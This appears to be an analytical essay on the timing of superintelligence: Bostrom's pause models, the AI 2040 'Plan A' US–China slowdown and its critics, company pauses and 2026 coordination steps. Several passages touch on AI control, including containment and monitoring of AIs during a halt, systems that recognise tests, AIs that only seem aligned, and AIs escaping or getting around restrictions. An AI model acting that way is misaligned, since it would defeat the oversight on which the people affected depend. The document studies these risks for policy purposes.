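| What people care about | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
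|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| Life expectancy, discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 15% |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 25% |
| The same, with diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

The waits differ by only a few years from row to row, but in every row, people who start with a 50% risk end up accepting at least a 15% chance that everyone dies.

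An average also hides large disagreements between people of different ages. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. By the basic formula, someone with 10 years left should want to launch after about four months, at a risk of 48%. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have reason to want an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would launch sooner. He rejects the opposite view, that about 70 years is a full life and people lose little by dying after that, which would favour the young and justify a longer wait. He argues that much of what makes extra years in old age unattractive is illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

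### Why the pause comes after AGI arrives

Bostrom then divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 runs from now until AGI is technically ready to launch, and Phase 2 is any deliberate delay after that. During Phase 1, researchers can study only weaker systems and develop methods they hope will still work on AGI. In Phase 2, they can test the real system under restrictions and use it to speed up their research. He expects them to solve the easiest problems first, so he splits Phase 2 into four subphases, each with less progress than the one before. The table shows his usual assumptions and how they would change a starting risk of 20%.

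| Subphase | Length | Share of remaining risk removed per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| 2d | Unlimited | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

The first 1.3 years of Phase 2 cut the risk almost in half, from 20% to 10.5%. If research removes 5% of the risk each year during Phase 1, a 1.3-year delay then would only cut it from 20% to 18.7%, and reaching 10.5% would take almost 13 years. The same delay, with the same number of ordinary deaths, therefore reduces the risk much more after AGI exists.

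Bostrom's results under these assumptions account for discounting, better lives after launch and diminishing returns. The starting risk is the risk of launching AGI today, and safety work reduces it during Phase 1.

| Years until AGI is available | Best pause if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
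| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Most of these pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points when a subphase ends and progress suddenly slows. The advice to pause briefly therefore depends heavily on how long Bostrom assumes fast progress will last, which nobody has measured. If risk started at 50% and fast progress continued for three years, a pause of 1.3 years would be too short.

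If people can also choose when AGI arrives, it is often best to hurry. Suppose AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20%. The best plan in the model is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. The risk at launch is 10.5%, compared with 9.4% if AGI arrives on schedule and people pause for 9.4 months. Hurrying adds about one percentage point of risk and brings the launch forward by about four and a half years. At Bostrom's death rate, about a tenth of the people alive today would die of ordinary causes in that time.

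This assumes that hurrying only shortens the time for early safety work. In practice, a rushed project might also have weaker security, less careful staff or closer rivals, any of which could make the starting risk higher than on the slower schedule.

Medicine could justify a longer pause by lowering the risk of death during it. With AGI available now and a starting risk of 80%, the best pause would grow from 6.3 to 18 years if a treatment for ageing arrived with AGI but before its launch, and cut the yearly risk of death to 1 in 1,400. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it would be almost 34 years. If the death rate doubled, perhaps because near-AGI systems helped people make new weapons, the best pause would shrink to 2.6 years.

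One commenter complained that Bostrom considers such treatments only as a variation on the main model and never estimates how likely they are. Others suggested preserving people's brains until medicine could revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait, but he noted that few people choose brain preservation and that research on ageing has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this research, which he sees as another reason to delay any pause as long as possible.

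### Letting safety tests decide

In the earlier versions of the model, people know the risk and choose a launch date in advance. In a further version, they start Phase 2 without knowing how dangerous the system is. They give equal probability to seven possible risk levels between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. Each time safety work has removed another 20% of the risk, they test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They then revise their estimate and decide whether to launch or keep working.

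By the first test, safety work has reduced the average risk to 40%. If the system passes, the estimated risk falls to about 24%, since a dangerous system would probably have failed. If it fails, the estimate rises to about 64%.

When AGI is already available and research removes 5% of the risk each year in subphase 2c, the average wait with testing is 1.4 years if the system's true starting risk was 1%, 4.9 years if it was 50%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%. A fixed pause is the same length in all three cases. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

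Testing can also lead to an earlier launch. If research removes 10% of the risk each year in subphase 2c, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. This is still an improvement by Bostrom's measure, because people spend less time waiting when the system is safe.

Each test in this model gives fresh evidence. Real tests can share a mistaken assumption, and a system may recognise that it is being tested, so passing several should lower people's estimate of the risk by less than it does in the model. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

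### If only survival counts

For someone who mainly wants humanity to survive, ordinary deaths are sad but aren't a reason to launch sooner, because new generations replace those who die. Waiting is dangerous only because of state risk, such as the risk of a war or pandemic that ends civilisation. If this state risk is h a year, and the risk of launching starts at p₀ and falls at a rate s, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

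exp(−ht) × (1 − p₀exp(−st))

This is highest when the risk of launching has fallen to

h/(h + s)

Binder (2021) set out this minimal model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which Bostrom cites. With a starting launch risk of 20%, a rate of safety progress of 20% a year and a state risk of 1% a year, the best time to launch is after about seven years, when the launch risk is 4.8%. By then, another year of research would reduce the launch risk by only about one percentage point, and the state risk would cancel that gain. Waiting this long raises the chance of survival from 80% to about 89%.

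With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the best time to launch under Bostrom's basic formula is after about three years, at a risk of 11%. If life after the launch is extremely long, m₁ is almost zero and Bostrom's threshold becomes m₀/(m₀ + r), which is Binder's rule with the 2.5% yearly death rate in place of the state risk. The formulas therefore differ over whether ordinary deaths are a reason to hurry.

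The survival rule is very sensitive to the state risk, as the table shows for the same starting risk and rate of progress.

| State risk per year | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 18.5 years |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 10.5 years |
| 1% | 4.8% | 7.2 years |
| 2% | 9.1% | 3.9 years |

Bostrom's four subphases make the difference even larger. If AGI is already available with a risk of 20%, someone who cares only about survival and puts the state risk at 1% a year should pause for 1.3 years, as Bostrom's model recommends. If the state risk is 0.1% a year, the pause should last about 33 years. Ord's estimates for pandemics and other existing dangers are even lower, so on those figures a brief pause is much too short.

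But the state risk may be far higher once AGI exists, because rivals could steal the system or it could escape. Subphase 2a cuts the risk of launching from 20% to 13.9%, but if keeping the system under restriction adds more than about 2% risk a month, launching immediately is safer. Gan's scenario suggests that a late pause might be too dangerous if it comes only after AI has far surpassed people.

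### Future people and the value of survival

Bostrom says that he leaves out future generations, and that he may never do the later work of including them. In the comments on his paper, he wrote that he would not defend this view as correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible one. Studying one consideration at a time is reasonable, but this omission matters so much that the resulting dates are not suitable as advice unless future generations are also taken into account.

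One commenter estimated how much longer people would wait to launch if they were willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for themselves alone is eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years, which cuts the risk that humanity ends at launch from about 19% to about 6%. The same sacrifice would delay the launch by at least four years in every case the commenter tested.

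Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom also misses much of what existing people want. They may want to live in a world they understand, want their children to have happy lives, or want the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for parents favours an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel out. That reply doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue, which favours waiting whenever waiting makes survival more likely.

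In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar objection. He guesses, without citing a survey, that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom had told Kulveit that someone can study the consequences of a decision without saying who should make it. That is true, but a company doesn't have permission to risk people's lives just because a calculation shows that a launch would benefit them on average.

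Other readers objected that extinction isn't the worst possible outcome. If the people who control superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, a failed launch might be worse than death. Bostrom's model leaves out this danger because it gives failure a value of zero from then on. Adding even a small chance of such a future could greatly lower the acceptable risk, depending on how bad that future was.

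One commenter objected to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the share of people who would die. The launch-or-never rule then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 97% of people. The commenter pointed out that the rule would justify killing about 97% of humanity to give the survivors 1,400 years each, which most people would consider monstrous. The commenter added that a 97% chance of extinction is even worse for anyone who cares about the future, because the surviving 3% could rebuild, while extinction is permanent.

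Bostrom replied that the launch-or-never rule is meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable, and his later models take other considerations into account. He also said that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance isn't, and that it would create an extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead. This answers the comparison with deliberate killing well, but not the point about extinction, since his later models still place no extra value on leaving somebody alive to carry on. The problem also arises at lower risks. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch in the basic model is after about nine years, when there is still a 32% chance that everyone will die.

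### Would the pause happen?

A plan to develop AI quickly and then pause is more dangerous if the pause never happens. The table uses the earlier example, in which AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%.

| | Build AGI now | Build AGI in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Best pause | 10.5% risk, launch after 1.3 years | 9.4% risk, launch after 5.8 years |
| No pause | 20% risk, launch immediately | 15.5% risk, launch after 5 years |

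Hurrying adds about one percentage point of risk if the pause happens and 4.5 points if it doesn't. For someone who cares only about survival, hurrying with a pause is worthwhile if the state risk in the years saved is above about 0.27% a year. Without the pause, that risk would have to be above 1.1% a year.

Bostrom acknowledges that pauses can go wrong. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause again. A national ban with a military exemption could move AI development into secret projects with less oversight, and an international ban might lead to cheating or become permanent.

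Bostrom finds the idea of the leading developer pausing alone and using its lead for safety work relatively attractive. Such a pause needs no new regulator, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that the current lead is only a few months. That might cover subphase 2a, which provides the fastest progress, but not the 1.3 years his model often favours.

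Anthropic's policy now has a similar limit. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This makes sense if a less careful rival would overtake it during a pause, but Anthropic now makes no promise to stop when the race is closest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called on AI companies to coordinate the speed of progress. Anthropic adopted only one part of his proposal on its own, which was to have outside evaluators work inside the company.

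Developers have nevertheless paused some of their work without such a pledge. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. According to *Path to Astra*, it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers six days later. That month Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

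OpenAI's September pause was broader. It covered training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it restarted training less than two weeks after the incident that led to the pause.

These pauses are evidence that companies will interrupt valuable work when something has visibly gone wrong, but weaker evidence that they would pause in the way Bostrom has in mind. Even the shortest pause in most of his scenarios lasts 3.6 months, and the pause would have to begin when AGI became available, whether or not there had been an incident. The company might also be under more pressure to launch then than ever before. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

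It may also be hard to tell when the pause should begin. Bostrom deliberately leaves AGI and superintelligence undefined, and he accepts that the real launch may be a series of small releases. A company could therefore pass the point where his model calls for a pause while believing it was still in Phase 1. To prevent this, developers could agree in advance on which test results would start the pause and which would end it.

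Ending a pause can be difficult too. A commenter worried that people following the model would wait forever, because next year's population will again have about 40 years left and will again decide to wait. The basic formula avoids this problem because the decision depends on the current risk, which will have fallen by then. But Bostrom thinks a pause could still continue indefinitely, because the people in charge may always be young and healthy enough to benefit from waiting. By the time they are old, others with the same interest may have replaced them.

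Competition makes this less likely, but it also makes a long enough pause harder to start. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to arrive, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period. Inspectors could check that both countries' biggest AI centres were idle.

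## AI 2040: Plan A, a negotiated slowdown in stages

Bostrom only outlines how the United States and China might pause together. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes such an agreement year by year and calls it Plan A. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040.

Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and their four co-authors assume that the American government makes good decisions, then try to predict what would follow, including attempts by other countries to cheat. They wrote it as a story because they think most AI policies prove unworkable when somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. They put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo.

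### The stages

| Stage | Dates in the scenario | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on training new models | 2029 | Both governments can monitor nearly all AI chips and are confident that nobody can steal trained models |
| Shared ceiling on capability, which both raise in step | 2030 to about 2035 | AI reaches about the level of the best human experts |
| Halt at that level | About 2035 to 2040 | People are very sure that these AIs are fully aligned |
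| Limited handover to the aligned AIs | Around 2040 | There is an alignment method that will reliably work for superintelligence |
| Superintelligence | 2040 or later | None, as this is the end state |

Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. In the first stage, the two governments allow sales only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. They find existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, which use too much electricity to hide easily. Scott Alexander, a member of the group that wrote the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects the governments to find about 98.5% of the chips. Each country then moves its chips to licensed data centres that the other can monitor. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take a year or two to develop.

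Training resumes in January 2030. Larsen (2026) explains in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that the freeze could last longer if the governments weren't yet confident in their protection against theft.

In the second stage, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba train stronger models under the shared ceiling. They have to publish their research and training methods, so that outside scientists can look for dangers and companies in other countries can catch up. Most of the gains come from more chips, not better algorithms, because inspectors can count chips but can't stop ideas from spreading. Having more chips also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as making a model reason in words that people can read.

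Safety during the halt depends mainly on containment. The AIs work in guarded data centres with connections too slow to smuggle out a copy of a model, and people and other AIs watch for suspicious behaviour. Researchers first try to get the AIs to do honest research, then put huge numbers of them to work on alignment. Ideally, this work would lead to a kind of AI whose behaviour people can prove things about, which would replace today's systems. Alexander allows about ten years for this, although the halt in the scenario lasts only about five. If alignment remains unsolved, the halt can continue indefinitely under Plan A.

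In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. The government pays every citizen a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. The dividend gives voters a reason to support the agreement, but might also make them reluctant to end the halt.

The handover is limited because people still run governments and make policy. Aligned AIs take final control only of the things that could destroy everything, such as nuclear weapons. If a president tried to launch them as part of a coup, the AI would refuse. Alexander argues that this removes most of the danger of waiting, so people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure about superintelligence. But people have to take a large step risk, because an AI that only seemed aligned would control the weapons.

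### Why the authors reject a much longer delay

Alexander wants people to get what they need from the agreement within a decade or two, mainly because he expects it to fall apart eventually. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

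Hidden chips are another reason. Alexander assumes China keeps the missing 1.5% of its chips and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The group calculates this project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.5%, which is a share of China's chips.

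Training also gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. A system that today needs a city-sized data centre might eventually need only a university department's computers. Inspectors would then have little chance of finding every dangerous project. Slowing these improvements enough to prevent this could require authoritarian controls or a general economic slowdown.

Alexander adds that the risk of other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, adds up during a delay. If this were the only reason to limit the delay, he thinks the wait could be somewhat longer than the other reasons allow. On Ord's estimates, it could be much longer.

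*Five counterintuitive insights* considers the breakdown of the agreement the biggest of these risks. The group puts the chance that the agreement collapses or seriously weakens within ten years at about 50%. The author personally puts the chance that a secret project overtakes it at about 20%. If the risk of breakdown stays at about 7% a year, a long agreement is very unlikely to last.

| Years the agreement has to last | Chance that it does |
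|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 40 | 6% |

The yearly risk could also fall if governments come to trust an agreement that has survived its first years, or rise as cheating becomes easier.

The same author guesses that the chance of a great future is 95% if ten years of Plan A go as the scenario describes, and 20% with no slowdown. Suppose a broken agreement leaves the world no better off than if there had never been one. A ten-year Plan A would have a 57.5% chance of leading to a great future (half of 95% plus half of 20%). A 40-year shutdown would have only a 25% chance, even if every shutdown that lasted led to a great future.

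The 95% figure is very optimistic. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A, and he isn't sure that a decade is enough to solve alignment. If Plan A had a 30% chance of leading to a great future when the agreement held, it would be as good as the 40-year shutdown, and below 30% the shutdown would be better. So people who agree about how quickly treaties decay can still disagree about how long to wait if they disagree about how hard alignment is.

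How a slowdown is used may matter more than how long it lasts. The author guesses that a crude ten-year slowdown, which limited computing power and made no exception for safety research, would have only a 50% chance of leading to a great future. A pause could also come too early. If AI had been paused before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, safety researchers might have had to throw away most of their work. By the time an early pause ended, there could also be more chips and less political support for another pause.

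### Plan S and Plan A*

The scenario sketches a longer shutdown, Plan S, which would stop all progress at the frontier for at least a few years. Larsen explains that its supporters have different conditions for restarting, such as better alignment research, reliable lie detectors, or enhanced or emulated humans.

Supporters of Plan S think the years of building stronger AI in Plan A are themselves too dangerous. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98% if the major companies keep advancing roughly as they do now, and would be hardly less worried if the public watched them closely. One of Plan A's authors replied that Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

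A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* similarly argued that no amount of regulation could control millions of AIs as clever as the best humans, and that superintelligence would appear within a few years. A Plan A author asked who would build it, since legal research would be open to inspection and a secret project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading companies had before the agreement. The author gave such a project about a 10% chance of reaching the level of the halt undetected before 2040. This is a good answer to the worry that people would cheat, but not to the worry that the legal AIs would get around their restrictions, which depends on how well they are contained.

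A total shutdown would make cheating more rewarding. Under Plan A, legal projects should stay well ahead of a small secret one, but if everyone else had stopped, the secret project could soon have the most powerful AI in the world. To prevent this, governments might have to dismantle much of the chip industry as well.

A participant in the same discussion as the 98% commenter suggested Plan A*, which keeps many of Plan A's measures but restricts the supply of chips instead of trying to stop algorithms from improving. The participant thought this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. Larsen's best estimate is that cutting the computing power for AI research to a tenth would make an intelligence explosion take about six times as long, with an 80% chance that the true multiple is between 3.5 and 8.

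Fewer chips also make a collapse of the agreement less dangerous. Tom Davidson, another critic, calls the extra chips in Plan A "dry tinder", because companies could quickly switch them to building more powerful AI if the agreement broke down. Kokotajlo thinks the world might then have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when the agreement began. If Larsen's estimate also holds for increases in computing power, a tenfold increase would make the new race about six times faster. Larsen agrees that a limit on chips would be easier to enforce.

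But Plan A* would leave fewer chips for AI systems doing useful work, including alignment research. Algorithms would also keep improving, so the same hidden stock of chips would become more dangerous every year.

Plan A deals with the extra chips by making them easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its data centres there, so if the agreement broke down, each would destroy its own machines before the other could seize them. Both would go back to a smaller stock of chips they had agreed on in advance.

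By the mid-2030s, however, AI would be doing most of the work in the American economy, and losing the new data centres would be a disaster. That gives both governments a strong reason to keep the agreement, but it might also make them hesitate to destroy any data centres. *Five counterintuitive insights* suggests keeping some specialised chips that can run only safer models. These could keep part of the economy going without being much use in a race.

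### Would monitoring work?

Monitoring looks affordable. The 80,000 Hours interview puts the initial equipment at less than $10 billion and estimates that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. But monitoring has to become more accurate as the number of chips grows. If a million hidden chips were enough for a dangerous project, inspectors would need to account for 99% of the chips in a world with 100 million. In the scenario, the American limit alone reaches the equivalent of 5 billion of today's high-end chips in 2032, and inspectors would then need to account for 99.98%.

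Publishing research helps people find safety problems, but it also helps secret projects. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates the effects of three policies.

| Policy | AI progress that secret projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Publish training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Let isolated experts publish agreed reports | 24% | 40% |
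| Keep nearly everything secret | 7% | 0% |

The commenter who feared extinction thinks that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Inspecting giant data centres would then be useless. The commenter would allow only people with security clearance to work on advanced AI and make it a serious crime to share the results. The United States has long restricted what experts can publish about radar and nuclear weapons.

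One of the plan's authors accepted that secrecy would have some benefits but thought it would make the public worse at judging AI risks. Another participant pointed out that the two governments would still have the algorithm and could each run it secretly. The commenter admitted that this would probably lead to extinction within three years too, and mainly hoped that secrecy would delay the discovery.

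Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress. It limits research, and companies have less to gain from inventing a better method if rivals can copy it at once. One author also argued that sudden breakthroughs that work with much less computing power are rare. People have long been free to look for algorithms that work like the brain and haven't found them, which is evidence that they are hard to find. But millions of expert-level AIs may be much better at finding one, so the risk probably grows during the halt.

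### Would governments make the right decisions?

Even with good monitoring, governments must still decide what to do with the results. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half a deal because it has no procedures for making decisions. *Five counterintuitive insights* predicts that each country will have its own regulator. Each could see the other's rules, and they would negotiate until the rules matched. That may work for details, but one government could consider the next rise in the ceiling safe while the other considered it reckless. The cautious solution is to leave the ceiling alone until both agree, but either government could then block a rise because it feared the other would gain more.

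Officials would also have to act on warnings, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face break-in. During the halt, acting on a warning could require shutting down systems that most of the economy depended on. The AI Futures Project hopes that AI forecasters will become reliable enough to persuade voters and politicians to choose good policies. But if the forecasters were misaligned, people would be taking advice from the systems they were trying to judge.

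Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likewise compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Mowshowitz answers that politics can change very quickly in a crisis, and that lockdowns and huge cash payments seemed impossible shortly before COVID. His point makes it easier to believe that governments would sign the agreement, but keeping it until 2040 is harder, because it would have to survive at least two American presidential elections.

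China might not sign. The AI Futures Project thinks it plausible that China would agree, because it shares many of America's worries about AI and is behind in the race, so it would gain from an enforced tie. Some of the critics Mowshowitz discusses think China would reject any agreement that kept it behind, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz agrees that it will be hard to find terms both would accept, but notes that many past agreements looked impossible until somebody signed them.

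The limits on robots may be even harder to negotiate than the limits on AI. *Plan A by AI 2040* points out that equal limits per person would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already had.

### If AI progress turns out to be slow

Many people reject Plan A because they don't expect superintelligence soon. Mowshowitz calls this the loudest objection and in some ways the best. He agrees that anyone who shares that expectation should oppose the plan. Alexander thinks the choice hardly matters if AI will only produce a few useful inventions in the 2040s.

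It would matter to people who needed those inventions. A ceiling has little effect while no company can reach it, but a freeze on training would delay useful AI that was never very dangerous. Companies would also have given up their trade secrets for nothing. People could still get a lot from the AI they already had. Kokotajlo thinks today's systems alone would, over 20 years, change the world about as much as the internet did.

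Governments could reduce the harm from being wrong by developing the monitoring equipment now and starting the freeze only when there is strong evidence that AI could soon automate its own development. If they waited for that evidence before developing the equipment, they might lose a year or two when they had the least time to spare.

### Steps towards coordination in 2026

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese developers, who rely heavily on American progress. Most of what happened in 2026 was closer to this approach than to a treaty, although little of it was compulsory.

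Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in June Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. President Trump had just signed an order creating a voluntary system for testing advanced models. Two members of Congress had published a draft bill that would require regular outside audits of frontier developers. An aide to one of them said the final version would make companies do whatever the auditors considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. Transformer expected strong opposition from House Democrats, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

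Employees of AI companies went further in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked governments to control the speed of frontier development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues respond that they aren't sure the benefits would outweigh the downsides, partly because governments might regulate badly. If pacing becomes necessary, they would set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

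This would slow AI much less than Plan A, but many of their recommendations would help prepare for a treaty, such as developing better ways to verify agreements between countries that don't trust each other. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, to give it more time and influence in negotiations. A larger lead might make China more eager to negotiate, but it would make the United States less willing to accept the tie that might attract China to a deal.

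In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for coordination between companies and international cooperation. These steps depend on Anthropic's rivals and on governments, whereas Anthropic could accept outside evaluators on its own, and did. Later that month, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence, according to Axios. These talks could be a first step towards the agreement in Plan A, but neither government has agreed to let the other count its chips or to stop training at any level.

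The White House accord, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed at the end of September, is even less demanding. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) describes a document of under 400 words with four main points. The accord calls for strong internal controls on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and asks companies to make sure their AI doesn't hack other systems "in unintended ways". The rules are voluntary and cover safeguards, not how capable a model may become.

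On 3 December the administration's Super Intelligence task force met executives from OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia to set deadlines for safety work under the accord, as The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports. Deadlines would make it easier to see whether the companies kept their promises. They could also justify delaying a model that wasn't ready, if the government were willing to enforce them.

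## How fast technological change alters the arguments

Plan A allows a year or two to develop monitoring equipment and about a decade to solve alignment. Whether that is long enough depends partly on how fast technology changes in the meantime. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that once AI can do most research, it will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

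To show what that would be like, they squeeze the events of 1925–2025 into ten years. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

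If technological change sped up, people would still think, argue and hold elections at their usual speed. If those sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through a century of ordinary technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### How they reach a century in a decade

The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the computing power used to train the largest models was growing about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms were making that power about three times as effective each year. The combined effect was like increasing training power more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running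 models grows 2.5 times a year. The number of AIs able to do research at a given level could then grow 25-fold a year. This growth would add little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of the work, but would add a huge amount once AI does as much as people do.

They estimate how much research a century in a decade would take with a standard economic model:

Growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

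Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. Doubling research effort less than doubles progress, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Progress also becomes harder as technology advances, because people find the easiest ideas first.

In this model, making progress ten times faster requires an immediate 21.5-fold increase in research (10 to the power of 1/0.75). Research then has to grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace as ideas become harder to find, which is another 29-fold increase over the decade. The total increase is about 620-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop getting bigger, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort. That is about ten million-fold in ten years,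 far more than the requirement.

The allowance for experiments is a guess, and more thinking may not make up for a shortage of experiments. If half of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, even instant thinking would only halve the total. The project could finish ten times faster only if those experiments took up no more than a tenth of the original time. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design much better experiments, run more of them at once, replace some with simulations and reuse old data.

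They also expect mathematics and computer science to progress much faster than drug development, so the compressed century could contain far more than a hundred years of progress in some fields and far less in others. This weakens Bostrom's reason for hurrying, which depends largely on medicine, unless AI can avoid the need for long human trials.

### Which decisions can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people must make some decisions before an aligned superintelligence could help with them. For other decisions, they accept some people's view that alignment is the only problem to solve in advance, because an aligned superintelligence could help with the rest.

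| Decision | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which drugs to investigate | Mostly | AI may soon search for them much faster than people can |
| How to control nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late in the process |
| Who may settle other star systems | Yes, if countries first agree not to settle them yet | Superintelligence could help people decide |
| How to prevent people from seizing power with AI | No | They could succeed before superintelligence exists and then control it |
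| How the United States and China will share power | No | The winner will have little reason to share |
| Who runs governments and AI companies | No | Leaders stay for years and take months to replace |

The row about sharing power applies only while neither country knows who will win. Each might then prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them, because a fifth of a vastly richer world would be enough for most purposes. Once one country has won, it gains nothing from that bargain.

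Most of the decisions that can't wait are about who will have power. They overlap with the constitutional questions MacAskill leaves open for viatopia, so a society can't postpone all of those questions until it gets there.

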